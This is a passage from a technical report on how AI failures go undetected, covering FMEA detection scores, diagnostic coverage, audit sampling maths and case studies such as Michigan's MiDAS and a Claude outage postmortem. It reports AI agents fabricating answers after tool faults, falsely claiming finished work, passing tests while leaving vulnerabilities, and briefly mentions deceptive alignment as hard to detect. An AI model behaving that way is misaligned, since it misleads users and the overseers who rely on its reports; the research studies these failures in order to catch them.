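Engineers have long rated how hard a failure is to detect on a scale from 1 to 10 instead of using a yes-or-no test. They do this in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, with their causes and effects. The team then scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, as Shefa and Topcu (2025) describe in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration*. A higher detection score means the failure or its cause is harder to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to rank the failures.

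The best-known version of the scale covers checks made while engineers are still designing a product. *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a reference card from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, defines a score of 1 as meaning that the checks will almost certainly detect the problem, and a 10 as meaning that they can't or won't detect it, or that no check exists. A 10 can therefore describe either of Bajaj's two kinds of blindness, so a later reader would not know from the score whether to install a known check or look for a new kind of evidence.

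AI systems often begin to fail after release, for which a scale for systems in service is more useful. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) ranks failures by the type of check that could find them:

| Score | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Automatic, continuous monitoring while the system runs |
| 4–5 | Planned, periodic checks while the system runs |
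| 6–7 | Planned, periodic checks offline |
| 8–9 | Unplanned tests or inspections offline |
| 10 | Nothing in service |

Within each band, the lower score means the check is more likely to succeed. Failure A would score 1. Failure B might score 6 or 7 if the insurer regularly reviews a batch of closed claims. If the insurer relies on complaints, the scale has no suitable row, and B might score 9 or 10.

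The scale also does not account for how often a planned check happens. A daily review and a yearly review of closed claims would receive the same score, although the yearly one could leave failure B undetected for months longer. This is a serious weakness for anyone using the score as a substitute for time to detection.

Different people may also give the same failure different scores. Quality Magazine's *Quality 101* (2005) calls the usual detection table highly subjective and says this makes consistent scoring difficult. Shefa and Topcu's comparison, *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, lists dependence on the analyst's judgement as a feature of FMEA. The direction of the scale can also cause confusion, because a higher number means that detection is less likely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to deceptive alignment,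 in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. It rates detection as "Extremely Low", which would be a 9 or 10 on the numerical scale.

AI companies have adopted similar scores with similar problems. NVIDIA, for example, gives a hazard 0.5 points if it is easily detectable, 1 if it is hard to detect and 2 if it comes from latent faults. It adds these points to a score for predictability and multiplies the sum by scores for severity and likelihood (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*). If predictability scores 1, moving a hazard from "easily detectable" to "latent faults" doubles its total risk, so the company needs a clear rule for choosing between the levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the scores, including those for detectability, and gave NVIDIA's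 framework 0% for a precisely defined methodology.

Teams can make scoring more consistent by naming the evidence that would reveal each failure before choosing a number. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) does this in an FMEA table for AI. For invented content, the evidence includes missing citations and contradictions with the source. For gradual changes in the data a system receives, it includes errors on "sentinel" cases (test cases with known answers). A team can then ask whether it collects this evidence, how often, and who looks at it. Two people are more likely to agree on those answers than on whether the chance of detection is "remote" or "very remote".

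The car industry has also begun to analyze monitoring separately. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for FMEA, added a supplementary analysis of monitoring and system response. According to Quality Training Portal, this analysis replaces the detection rating with criteria for monitoring. It also covers how the system responds after it detects a fault, since a prompt response can make the effect less severe.

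### Diagnostic coverage

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment such as emergency valves and gas detectors, which must work when something goes wrong. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the equipment from acting when needed. Such failures are usually hidden, because a valve that has jammed open looks like any other open valve until somebody tries to close it. Manufacturers therefore build in automatic tests. Diagnostic coverage, or DC, is the share of dangerous failures that these tests reveal:

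DC = λ_DD ÷ (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and λ_DU is the rate of those they miss. If a valve has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its tests detect nine, the coverage is 90%. *DC*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, lists the coverage bands in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

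Manual tests can find some of the remaining failures. exida's *How to Calculate Proof Test Coverage* defines proof test coverage as the share of undetected dangerous failures that a manual test reveals. If automatic tests find 90% of failures and a manual test finds 80% of the rest, the two together find 98%. The remaining 2% stay hidden until someone needs the valve. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a guide to calculating the reliability of safety systems, notes that this is too late to discover a failure. The equivalent for an insurer is a wrong rejection that it discovers only because the customer appeals.

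Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, measured something close to diagnostic coverage for AI software that detects pedestrians from a car's camera. In a driving simulator, they required the software to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres in front of the car with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. A separate monitor checked the software's output for violations. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstacles, the software violated the requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%).

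That would be medium coverage in the machine-safety bands, but 31 failures are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%, which covers parts of the low, medium and high bands. In both misses, the software had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. Coverage on real roads would be lower if such mislabelling were more common there than in the simulator.

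Coverage can also be high while the worst failures go unnoticed, because it counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. Suppose the insurer has 50 crashes like A in a year and one failure like B. Its alarms reveal 50 of the 51 failures, which is 98% coverage. At €8,000 a day, the missed failure costs customers €1.48 million over 185 days, while the 50 crashes together cost them €400,000. The insurer should therefore calculate coverage separately for each entry or affected party.

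Applying coverage to AI also extends it beyond its original definition. The definition in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, which Schneider Electric's *DC* quotes, refers only to hardware failures. Analysts estimate hardware coverage by checking whether the tests would reveal each part's failure. This requires a list of the parts and knowledge of how such parts fail, and nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

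Even hardware manufacturers can overestimate coverage. SINTEF reports that the failure rates in their analyses are often at least ten times lower than those observed in operation, and names overestimated coverage as one possible reason. Another is that the analyses leave out systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, software or operation rather than from wear. Most AI failures are systematic, so an insurer should be wary of a supplier's coverage figure that excludes systematic failures.

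### How long a random audit takes

For failures that no alarm covers, the most direct check is to have people review a random sample of cases. The expected time until they first catch one depends on the number of cases they review each day (n), the share of those cases that are wrong (p), and the probability that a reviewer recognises a wrong case (d).

Each check catches an error with probability p × d. Let E be the expected number of checks up to and including the first catch. The reviewers always make the first check. With probability 1 − pd it catches nothing, and they are back where they started, with E more checks to expect. This gives:

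E = 1 + (1 − pd)E

Solving for E gives 1/(pd) checks. At n checks a day, the expected wait for the first catch is:

1/(n p d) days

Suppose the insurer checks 20 claims a day and its reviewers recognise 80% of wrong decisions. Failure B affects 10 of the 2,000 daily claims, so p is 0.005 for a sample of all claims. The expected wait is 1/(20 × 0.005 × 0.8), or 12.5 days.

Because this is an average, the real wait could be much longer. After 12.5 days there is still a 37% chance that the reviewers have caught nothing. The chance that k checks all catch nothing is (1 − pd)^k. For a 95% chance of at least one catch, the insurer needs this to be no more than 0.05, so:

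k ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pd)

With pd equal to 0.004, this requires 748 checks, or about 37 days.

All ten errors are among the 200 rejected claims, so the insurer can find an error much sooner by sampling only from those. The error rate in the sample rises to 0.05, and the expected wait falls to 1.25 days.

| Sample | Error rate in sample | Expected wait for first catch | Checks for a 95% chance of a catch |
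|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 0.005 | 12.5 days | 748 (about 37 days) |
| Rejected claims only | 0.05 | 1.25 days | 74 (about 4 days) |

The narrower sample finds failure B ten times faster with no extra work, but it can't find the overpayments in failure E because it excludes approved claims. If the insurer splits its 20 checks equally between rejected and other claims, the expected time to detection is 2.5 days for B and about 11 days for E. How to divide the checks depends on how much the insurer knows about where errors are likely to be.

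Even when an audit of 100 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could be several percent. In a separate set of 100 ordinary driving scenarios, the monitor tested by Yang and Wang gave no false alarms, but they calculated that the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. Likewise, if reviewers find no errors in 100 rejected claims, the true rate of errors they can recognise could be as high as 3.6%. Since they recognise only 80% of errors, up to 4.5% of rejections could be wrong, which would affect nine customers a day, almost as many as failure B.

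### From one caught error to a recognised failure

The audit formula gives how long it takes to catch the first error, but time to detection runs until someone who can act on the failure recognises it. A reviewer who finds one wrong rejection will probably correct it, pay the customer and move on to the next file, while the assistant continues to reject ten valid claims a day.

The reviewer's response is often reasonable, because almost any claims process makes some mistakes. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejected two claims a day before failure B began and ten a day afterward. Even at the old rate, reviewers checking 100 rejections over five days would have a 55% chance of finding at least one error, so finding one can't show that the error rate has risen.

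A better rule is to investigate whenever reviewers find at least three errors in the 100 rejections they check over five days. At the old error rate, this would happen by chance in about 5% of five-day periods. With failure B, it would happen in about 77% of them, so the insurer would usually recognise the failure within a week or two. That is slower than the 1.25 days it takes to catch the first error, but much faster than the 180 days in the register.

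This works only if someone counts the errors together. If five reviewers share the 20 daily checks, each will find a wrong rejection about once every six days, which may seem like ordinary bad luck. Engineers have an established method for combining such findings, the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Pan and colleagues recommend using one for AI, with a common classification of incidents. Without that classification, three reviewers might record the same underlying problem as "missing receipt", "policy misread" and "customer error".

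### When the right answer comes late or not at all

The formula also assumes that reviewers can tell, on the day they check a claim, whether the assistant decided it correctly, but the evidence often arrives later. If the insurer learns that a rejection was wrong only when an appeal ends 60 days afterwards, the expected wait before it first catches a wrong rejection rises from 1.25 days to 61.25. Hiring more reviewers can shorten the 1.25 days but not the 60-day wait for the appeal.

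The problem is harder when the evidence never reaches the reviewer. Suppose half of the wrong rejections occur because the upload system loses customers' receipts. The reviewer sees a file without a receipt and agrees with the rejection, so d is zero for these claims and no number of checks will find the errors. If d is still 0.8 for the other half, the average is 0.4 and the formula gives an expected wait of 2.5 days. That figure is correct but misleading, because reviewers will find errors only in the half where the receipts weren't lost. After the insurer fixes those, the audit will find no more errors, while five customers a day continue to lose money. To find the remaining errors, the insurer would have to ask a sample of rejected customers what they had sent.

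SINTEF's handbook describes the same problem in industrial equipment. A valve may close during every routine test but fail to close in an emergency because the pipe pressure is higher. Reliability calculations often assume that manual tests find every failure, so the handbook adds a separate term for failures that testing can't reveal.

The insurer can estimate d by adding some claims with known answers to the reviewers' work and counting how many of the errors they catch. This may overestimate d, because the people who prepare the test claims can only include errors they have thought of. Reviewers may also be less critical when they can see the assistant's decision and explanation, so the test should show them what they would see in a real review.

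### Estimating detectability from the failures already found

Most estimates of detectability come from failures that someone has already detected, so they make failures look easier to detect than they are. Suppose ten failures begin at the insurer in one year. Alarms reveal six, audits reveal two after about 100 days each, and two are still running undetected. The insurer's records contain eight failures, so its alarms appear to have caught 75% of them, when the true figure is 60%. The average time to detection is also too short because it omits the two longest-running failures.

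The bias is likely to be worst for the failures that matter most to this measurement. Failures of evaluation, in which the tools for measuring quality are faulty, make up only 10% of Bajaj's collection. She considers this a substantial undercount, because such failures trigger no alarm and users can't trace their complaints to them. Her formal test has a related difficulty, since someone must already know that the system is failing before they can establish that every measurement looks normal during the failure.

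Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify the causes of failures but decline to calculate failure rates from them, because the reports rarely include the number of times a system ran without failing. Detection scores call for the same caution because they cover only failures that a team has imagined, including those it scores 10 because it believes its checks would miss them.

Random audits reduce this problem because they select cases whether or not anyone suspects an error. They still miss errors that reviewers can't recognise. Another approach is to cause failures deliberately, so that the total is known in advance. The insurer could insert wrong rejections into a test copy of its system and count how many its checks find. Yang and Wang had this advantage in their simulator, where they knew that the object labelled as a statue was really a pedestrian. They propose a rule that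 forbids the software from labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can apply this rule because it has a record of what every object is, but the computer in a car on the road would need another way to identify pedestrians.

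## How AI failures stay unnoticed in running systems

Most alarms used to monitor AI systems were developed for ordinary software, which usually crashes, slows down or returns an error when something goes wrong. Studies of running systems, and of test systems that researchers broke on purpose, show several ways an AI system can fail without doing any of these. Many of the documented cases combine two or three of these ways.

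### Monitoring that checks only whether an answer arrived

Standard monitoring counts error codes, measures response times and tests whether a service is reachable. Bajaj points out that these checks show whether a response arrived, but not whether it was right. The insurer's failure B would pass all three, because each of the ten claimants gets a letter on time from a service that is running.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services. Automatic monitors reported the rest. In other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Many teams had adapted their monitors from other kinds of service, and users were often the ones to report invalid answers from a model. But 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably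 explains part of the gap, and monitoring may have improved since. Incidents reported by people also didn't necessarily go unnoticed for long, since a customer can complain within minutes.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests can have the same weakness as monitors. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model plan and edit code over several steps. Some tasks were to write a safe version of insecure code, and others were to fix a known vulnerability in an open-source project. After discarding 20 runs without valid output, the researchers had records of 1,030 runs.

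Results that ran and passed the available functional tests went through a scanner for insecure code and a scoring rule for dangerous combinations, such as user input that could reach a system command. These checks flagged 252 results. The researchers read them all, confirmed 170 as silent failures and dismissed 82 as false alarms. In 39 of the 170, the agent had attempted a defence but left a plausible way around it.

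In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the repair passed. Leaving out a necessary protection in this way was the most common type of failure, with 82 cases. In another 52, the agent introduced a new vulnerability. The remaining 36 had a defence that was too weak.

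Several frameworks included an agent to review the work, but it rarely flagged the flaw. In one run, a planning agent divided a task into steps but left out any restriction on which files a user could open. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it matched the plan. A reviewer doesn't help much if it works from the same incomplete requirements.

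The 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces (16.5%) do not give a reliable failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose their second and third batches of tasks partly to find more examples of particular failure patterns. The 1,030 traces also include runs that failed the ordinary tests, which by definition could not be silent failures. The 170 cases are not independent, because 107 of them come from 26 tasks, and on each of these at least three frameworks left the same type of vulnerability. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models might produce fewer such failures or different ones. The judgements were also difficult, and a second researcher who independently coded 35 cases disagreed with the first about whether five of them were failures.

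### Errors that disappear between components

An AI service usually consists of many connected programs, so an error in one has to pass through several others before it reaches a person, and information can be lost at each step. When Wu's evening digest failed, for example, the alert gave only a generic gateway code. The assistant's main AI provider was unavailable, and other jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota during the day. The backup provider's reply explained this, but the first program wrapped the reply in a gateway error, the second never read the text inside, and the third passed on only the error code and its standard name. Each step was reasonable on its own, but together they kept the explanation from reaching the operator.

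An error can also leave no visible sign. In the same system, an automatic tool added a validation step to eight scripts but left out a line the step needed to run. A guard in the scripts let them continue after an error, so all eight skipped the validation and every test still passed.

The two silent faults in Pandey and Singh's catalogue also arose between components. The first was a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. Their test software kept conversation histories in a shared store. When two requests ran at the same time, each read the history, waited for the model's reply and wrote back its own version, so the later write erased what the earlier one had added. Parts of one conversation could also end up in another. With five simultaneous sessions, the software kept almost all the context it should have when it switched between AI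 providers, but with 100 it kept about 28%. Every request returned a success code, and Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they were running a benchmark that measured continuity in conversations.

The second fault affected LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. A model can call several software tools at once, sending each call in numbered fragments. LiteLLM reset its counter for each fragment, so every fragment was numbered zero. The receiving program then joined the instructions for different tools into one invalid string and saved it in the conversation history. The fault went unnoticed until the next turn, when it caused an error that looked like a network problem. A developer found the cause by inspecting the raw fragments.

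These explanations of why failures go unnoticed are useful, but they come from a small and selective catalogue. Pandey and Singh rejected most of the dozens of bug reports they considered, because they required a persistent public record and a fully understood cause. They found no report about a model's own behaviour that met these requirements, so one of their five categories is empty. The paper is also inconsistent, because its abstract attributes both silent faults to Pandey and Singh's own testing, while the catalogue attributes the second to a public bug report.

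### Gradual changes in inputs and models

Some failures begin without any change to the organisation's own software. A supplier may update its model without notice, as developers suspected with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system can also become outdated as the world changes. Bajaj's collection includes an assistant that retrieved documents from an outdated index and gave superseded guidance on Basel III, a set of international banking rules, for 120 days.

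Slow changes are particularly hard to detect if the alarm compares each period with the one before. Suppose failure B had begun with one wrong rejection a day, and the daily number had risen by one each week, reaching ten in the tenth week. The insurer would normally reject about 1,330 claims a week, and chance typically moves that figure by about 35. A comparison with the previous week would have to detect a rise of seven, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation. A comparison with a fixed baseline from before the failure would show about 70 extra rejections in the tenth week, twice the usual variation.

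Rerunning a fixed set of test cases would catch many changes a supplier makes to the model, because the inputs stay the same. But it would miss the outdated banking guidance, because the expected answers in the test set would be outdated too. The insurer therefore needs both the fixed test cases and a regular sample of new claims.

Whether a failure is noticed also depends on what operators measure. Bajaj cites a study by Mukund Pandey, an engineer at Meta, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed this decline.

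### Evaluations that stop working

Sometimes a failure goes unnoticed because the check meant to detect it is broken. Wu's system ran 827 governance checks, which were automatic tests of whether the system still followed its operator's rules. The program that ran them read the code for each check from one field in a configuration file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so for months the program ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass. The problem was discovered when a new check failed a sabotage test, in which someone deliberately breaks a rule to see whether the check detects it.

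Diagnostic tools can mislead people in a similar way. The system's backups to an external drive began to fail because the operating system was blocking access to the drive. It was also blocking the tools the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the diagnostic software recorded as normal. The operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before they found the cause in the operating system's log. They then changed the tools to record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

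A check can also fail because it depends on the system it is supposed to test. Bajaj gives the example of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. The audits treated Horizon's own figures as correct. The insurer could make the same mistake with failure D by checking the monthly return against the same database from which the complaints are missing. The two totals would then agree every month.

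### Language models that turn errors into plausible text

Older software could lose an error or report it badly. A language model can also write a convincing story around one. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and describes four cases. In the most striking one, a nightly job used a language model to extract findings from about 290 notes and then to look for themes across them. It went wrong in five steps:

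1. A malformed character in text from the web interrupted the program that was writing a request to the model, so the request was incomplete.
2. The software in front of the model rejected the request and returned an error message.
3. A logging function printed the message to the same channel that carried the model's findings, so the job saved the error as a finding.
4. The model then looked for themes in the saved material and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and the crisis did not exist.
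5. The system sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

Every automated test passed throughout. The most important fix was to send the diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which took a single symbol in the code.

In another case, the system stored an automatic alert in the user's chat history as if it were an ordinary message. The user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, and the model responded with instructions to change the computer's security settings. Wu attributes both failures to the input the system gave the model. This diagnosis is reasonable, though a model that reliably pointed out apparent error messages would have prevented the first failure.

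Experiments suggest that whether agents report a failure depends heavily on the form of the error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and deliberately caused nine types of fault. Agents fabricated an answer up to 38% of the time when a fault returned partial data, but tended to report the failure when a tool refused outright. For the insurer, a policy database that returns half a customer's record is therefore more dangerous than one that returns nothing. The assistant might reject a claim because the relevant cover was in the missing half, and give a plausible explanation for the decision.

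Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual output and told the agent what to correct. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found a simpler remedy for a narrower problem. It used 1,024 questions that each required an exact value from a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. Adding one sentence to the instructions, naming an alternative to answering, cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

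Agents may also claim to have finished work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the actual state of simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they were done, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of completion. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular system.

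Asking another language model whether a task succeeded may not reliably identify failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested this on simulated airline and retail customer service. The judging model labelled 99% of runs as failures. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the judge's confidence score was higher for the failed run only 43% of the time, which is no better than chance. Success depended on whether the agent had made the right database changes, but the judge saw only the conversation, which could end just as politely either way. The test used one judge and one prompt, and a judge with access to the database would have had a much easier task.

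The same study had more success with the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It measured how far these were from their usual values in successful runs. This distance was greater for the failed run than for the successful one 79% of the time. When the study excluded runs in which a tool had reported an error, the figure fell to 62%, so failures with no outward sign were still hard to find.

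### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Wu's study is unusual because it follows a single system over time and records how people eventually discovered each failure. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and used eight AI providers. It had 4,286 software tests in addition to its governance checks. Wu documented 22 incidents, all silent, between 9 April and 2 June 2026.

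Eight of the incidents involved a forgotten operational step or a blocked diagnostic tool. In one, the operators wrote, tested and registered a new daily job but never added it to the schedule, so it didn't run and produced no log that could contain an error. Five incidents involved lost or diluted errors, four involved wrong assumptions about how the system would run, four involved fabrication, and one came from a quirk of the operating system.

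The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu argues that this time depended less on the complexity of the faulty code than on how far the fault was from anything anyone was watching. The examples support this, since one of the faults was just a missing line in a schedule. The 60-day figure is doubtful, however, because the operators spent several weeks of that time investigating the failed backup. They evidently knew that something was wrong, so by the definitions used here much of the 60 days was repair time. On the other hand, the study could not have recorded a failure that went unnoticed for six months, because the system had been running only since early March.

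A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures, typically by noticing that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The operators later set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, and this continued to find more failures than the automated checks did. Wu presents the 70% as a qualitative estimate and acknowledges that this operator may have been unusually attentive. The software tests found almost none of these failures, which is to be expected because any failure they caught would not have entered the collection.

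Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks could have prevented them. The checks already in place would have fully caught none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The operators added new checks after each incident, and Wu judged that these would largely block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

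The 0% has the same selection problem as the software tests, because any failure that the checks had prevented would not have become an incident. The checks missed these 15 failures, but they may have prevented others. The 87% is an assessment of the new checks, not a count of recurrences they stopped. The difference between the two figures still makes sense, because people write checks for problems they know about. The checks are therefore much better at stopping an old failure than at finding a new one.

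The study is also limited to one system with one human operator. That operator and an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents without an independent coder. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision. Wu discloses all of this and has published the incident reports, so others can check the counts. The reports are less useful for checking the interpretation, because the same two parties ran the system, explained its failures and assessed the repairs. The descriptions of individual mechanisms are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

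### Silent failures in public incidents

Bajaj's collection covers many organisations, although in much less depth. Of her 36 public incidents, she classed 19 as silent. The share and the typical time to detection differ greatly between types of failure:

| Type of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
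| Integration, such as outdated search results | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced update | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, such as a misleading benchmark | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

The order is plausible, because ordinary monitoring can detect an overloaded server, while a faulty evaluation produces reassuring figures. But four or five incidents are too few for a reliable median. The evaluation class is also silent by definition, because Bajaj uses it for cases where the measuring equipment has failed. Excluding this class lowers the share of silent incidents from 53% to 45% (14 of 31).

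Some entries don't fit the collection well. Bajaj describes it as a set of failures in deployed language models, but her sources include the inquiry into Horizon, a system that dates from 1999. One evaluation entry concerns a model tuned to do well on a multiple-choice test, and another concerns a benchmark whose questions had leaked into training data. It is hard to say when either failure began in a running system, so it is unclear what their detection times of 720 and 1,440 hours measure.

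Bajaj assigned all the labels herself. Mukund Pandey (not the Pandey who co-wrote the catalogue of gateway faults) then classified 20 incidents and agreed with her every time. Bajaj cites his work and discloses the connection, which need not have affected his answers. More importantly, he received only the definitions of the failure types. His agreement supports her classification of incidents by failure type, but nobody independently checked whether the incidents were silent or how long they took to detect.

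The reference list also contains mistakes. One entry points to Wu's paper but gives it a different title and lists four authors who did not write it. Another gives the wrong title for *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. These errors do not directly change the incident data, but they show that some details went unchecked, which matters in a dataset that relies so heavily on one person's reading of the sources. The figures are reasonable evidence that silent failures occur in many kinds of organisation, but weak evidence of how common they are.

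### Why these studies don't give an overall rate

The studies by Wu, Bajaj, Pandey and Singh, and Bai and colleagues cover material ranging from a personal assistant to court records. In all of them, systems failed in ways that the existing checks did not measure. People usually found the failure by comparing the output with something outside those checks, such as a security scan, a technical specification or their own idea of a good digest. The studies agree partly because of how a silent failure is defined. It is more informative that these failures occurred even where the checks were numerous and well maintained.

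None of the studies can show what proportion of all AI failures are silent. Wu included only silent ones. Bajaj relied on events that had been discovered and made public, which favours severe cases. Pandey and Singh looked for faults they could fully explain, and Bai and colleagues looked for varied examples of insecure code. A proper estimate would require randomly sampling running systems, randomly sampling their outputs, and establishing the right answer in each case.

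Even then, the result would depend on what the researchers counted, just as the insurer's diagnostic coverage did. Suppose the same year had 50 crashes like A and one each of the other four failures, which are all silent. Silent failures would make up 80% of the kinds of failure (four of five), but 7% of the occurrences (4 of 54). If the researchers added up the days each failure was running, silent failures would account for 93% of the total (677 of 727).

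## Who is placed to notice: a case for each affected party

When no alarm covers a failure, somebody has to notice it, and the people it harms are often the first who could. Some see at once that something is wrong and know whom to tell, while others see nothing or see something that looks normal. Knowing who is harmed therefore gives a rough idea of how long a failure will last. The real cases in this section, one for each class of affected party, show where that idea holds and where it doesn't.

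### How harm turns into a signal

A harm reveals a failure only if the person harmed sees some effect, recognises it as wrong and has somewhere to report it. Whoever receives the reports must then look at them together, because one complaint is rarely enough to tell a fault from bad luck. If any step is missing, the failure continues until someone finds it through an audit or by chance.

The insurer's failure A passes every step. In failure B, customers can't tell that the rejection is wrong because they have nothing to compare it with.

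A rough calculation shows how much the ability to compare matters. Suppose 5% of rejected customers complain, whether or not the rejection was right. Before failure B began, 190 rejections a day produced 9.5 complaints. Failure B adds ten rejections, and therefore half a complaint a day. If customers complain independently of one another, the typical chance variation in a total is about its square root. Let b be the usual number of complaints a day and s the extra number that the failure causes. After T days the extra complaints come to sT and the chance variation to √(bT). The extra complaints reach twice the chance variation when:

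T = 4b ÷ s²

With b at 9.5 and s at 0.5, this takes 152 days. Suppose the insurer's letters name the policy clause and list the documents the assistant relied on, so that 20% of wrongly rejected customers complain. The extra complaints rise from 0.5 to 2 a day, and T falls to 9.5 days. Quadrupling the extra complaints cuts T by a factor of 16 because T is inversely proportional to the square of s.

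Both figures assume that somebody knows the usual level and counts the complaints together, just as the insurer has to combine its reviewers' findings.

### Individuals: Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people who had received state unemployment benefits had committed fraud. It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and judged cases going back as far as 2007.

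MiDAS was AI only in a loose sense, since it seems to have applied rules that programmers had written, not a model trained on data. The AI Incident Database still lists the case, and its reports include The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016). The case is useful here because of how people found the errors, which had little to do with the kind of software.

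Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, which accounts for the figure of at least 20,000 false accusations. About 28,000 other cases had involved some human work. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a reversal rate of 47.5% for those it had reviewed that year. If the rate was the same for all 28,000, the total number of false accusations would be about 33,000. Bridge Michigan has since put the number of people with valid claims whom the system flagged at 40,000.

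The people MiDAS accused were better placed to notice the error than the insurer's customers in failure B, because they knew whether they had lied to the agency. The consequences were also hard to miss, since some people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars and some faced criminal charges.

They had more trouble complaining. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The audit also called on the agency to explain its accusations better. People who don't know what they are accused of doing can deny it, but they can't easily show where the system went wrong.

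Many people did appeal, and they usually won. Open Minds cites an auditor's review of February 2016, which found that appeals confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases. This was strong evidence of a fault for anyone who looked at the appeals as a group, although it would not prove on its own that 92% of all accusations were false, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't. Judges had mentioned a problem with the system's data in many of their decisions, but each decision settled only one person's case.

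Journalists helped to connect the cases. By April 2016 a local television station had spent a year reporting on people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). MiDAS stopped running without human backup in August 2015, so someone able to act had presumably recognised the problem by then, which puts the time to detection at up to 22 months. That autumn the agency said that employees would start to double-check the system's findings. The review that measured the error rate appeared in December 2016, more than three years after the first automated decisions.

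These people could see the harm and knew it was wrong, but the failure lasted almost two years because the notices were poor and nobody added up the appeals.

### Customers: three faults in Claude

Customers have some advantages over people who receive a single decision. They use a service repeatedly, so they can compare today's results with last week's. They can also compare experiences with other customers, and the company has a commercial reason to listen to them because they can leave.

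Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case where these advantages helped, but slowly. Three faults in the company's servers made its AI model Claude give worse answers during August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September, with the last platform due by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
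| Odd characters or code errors appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 |

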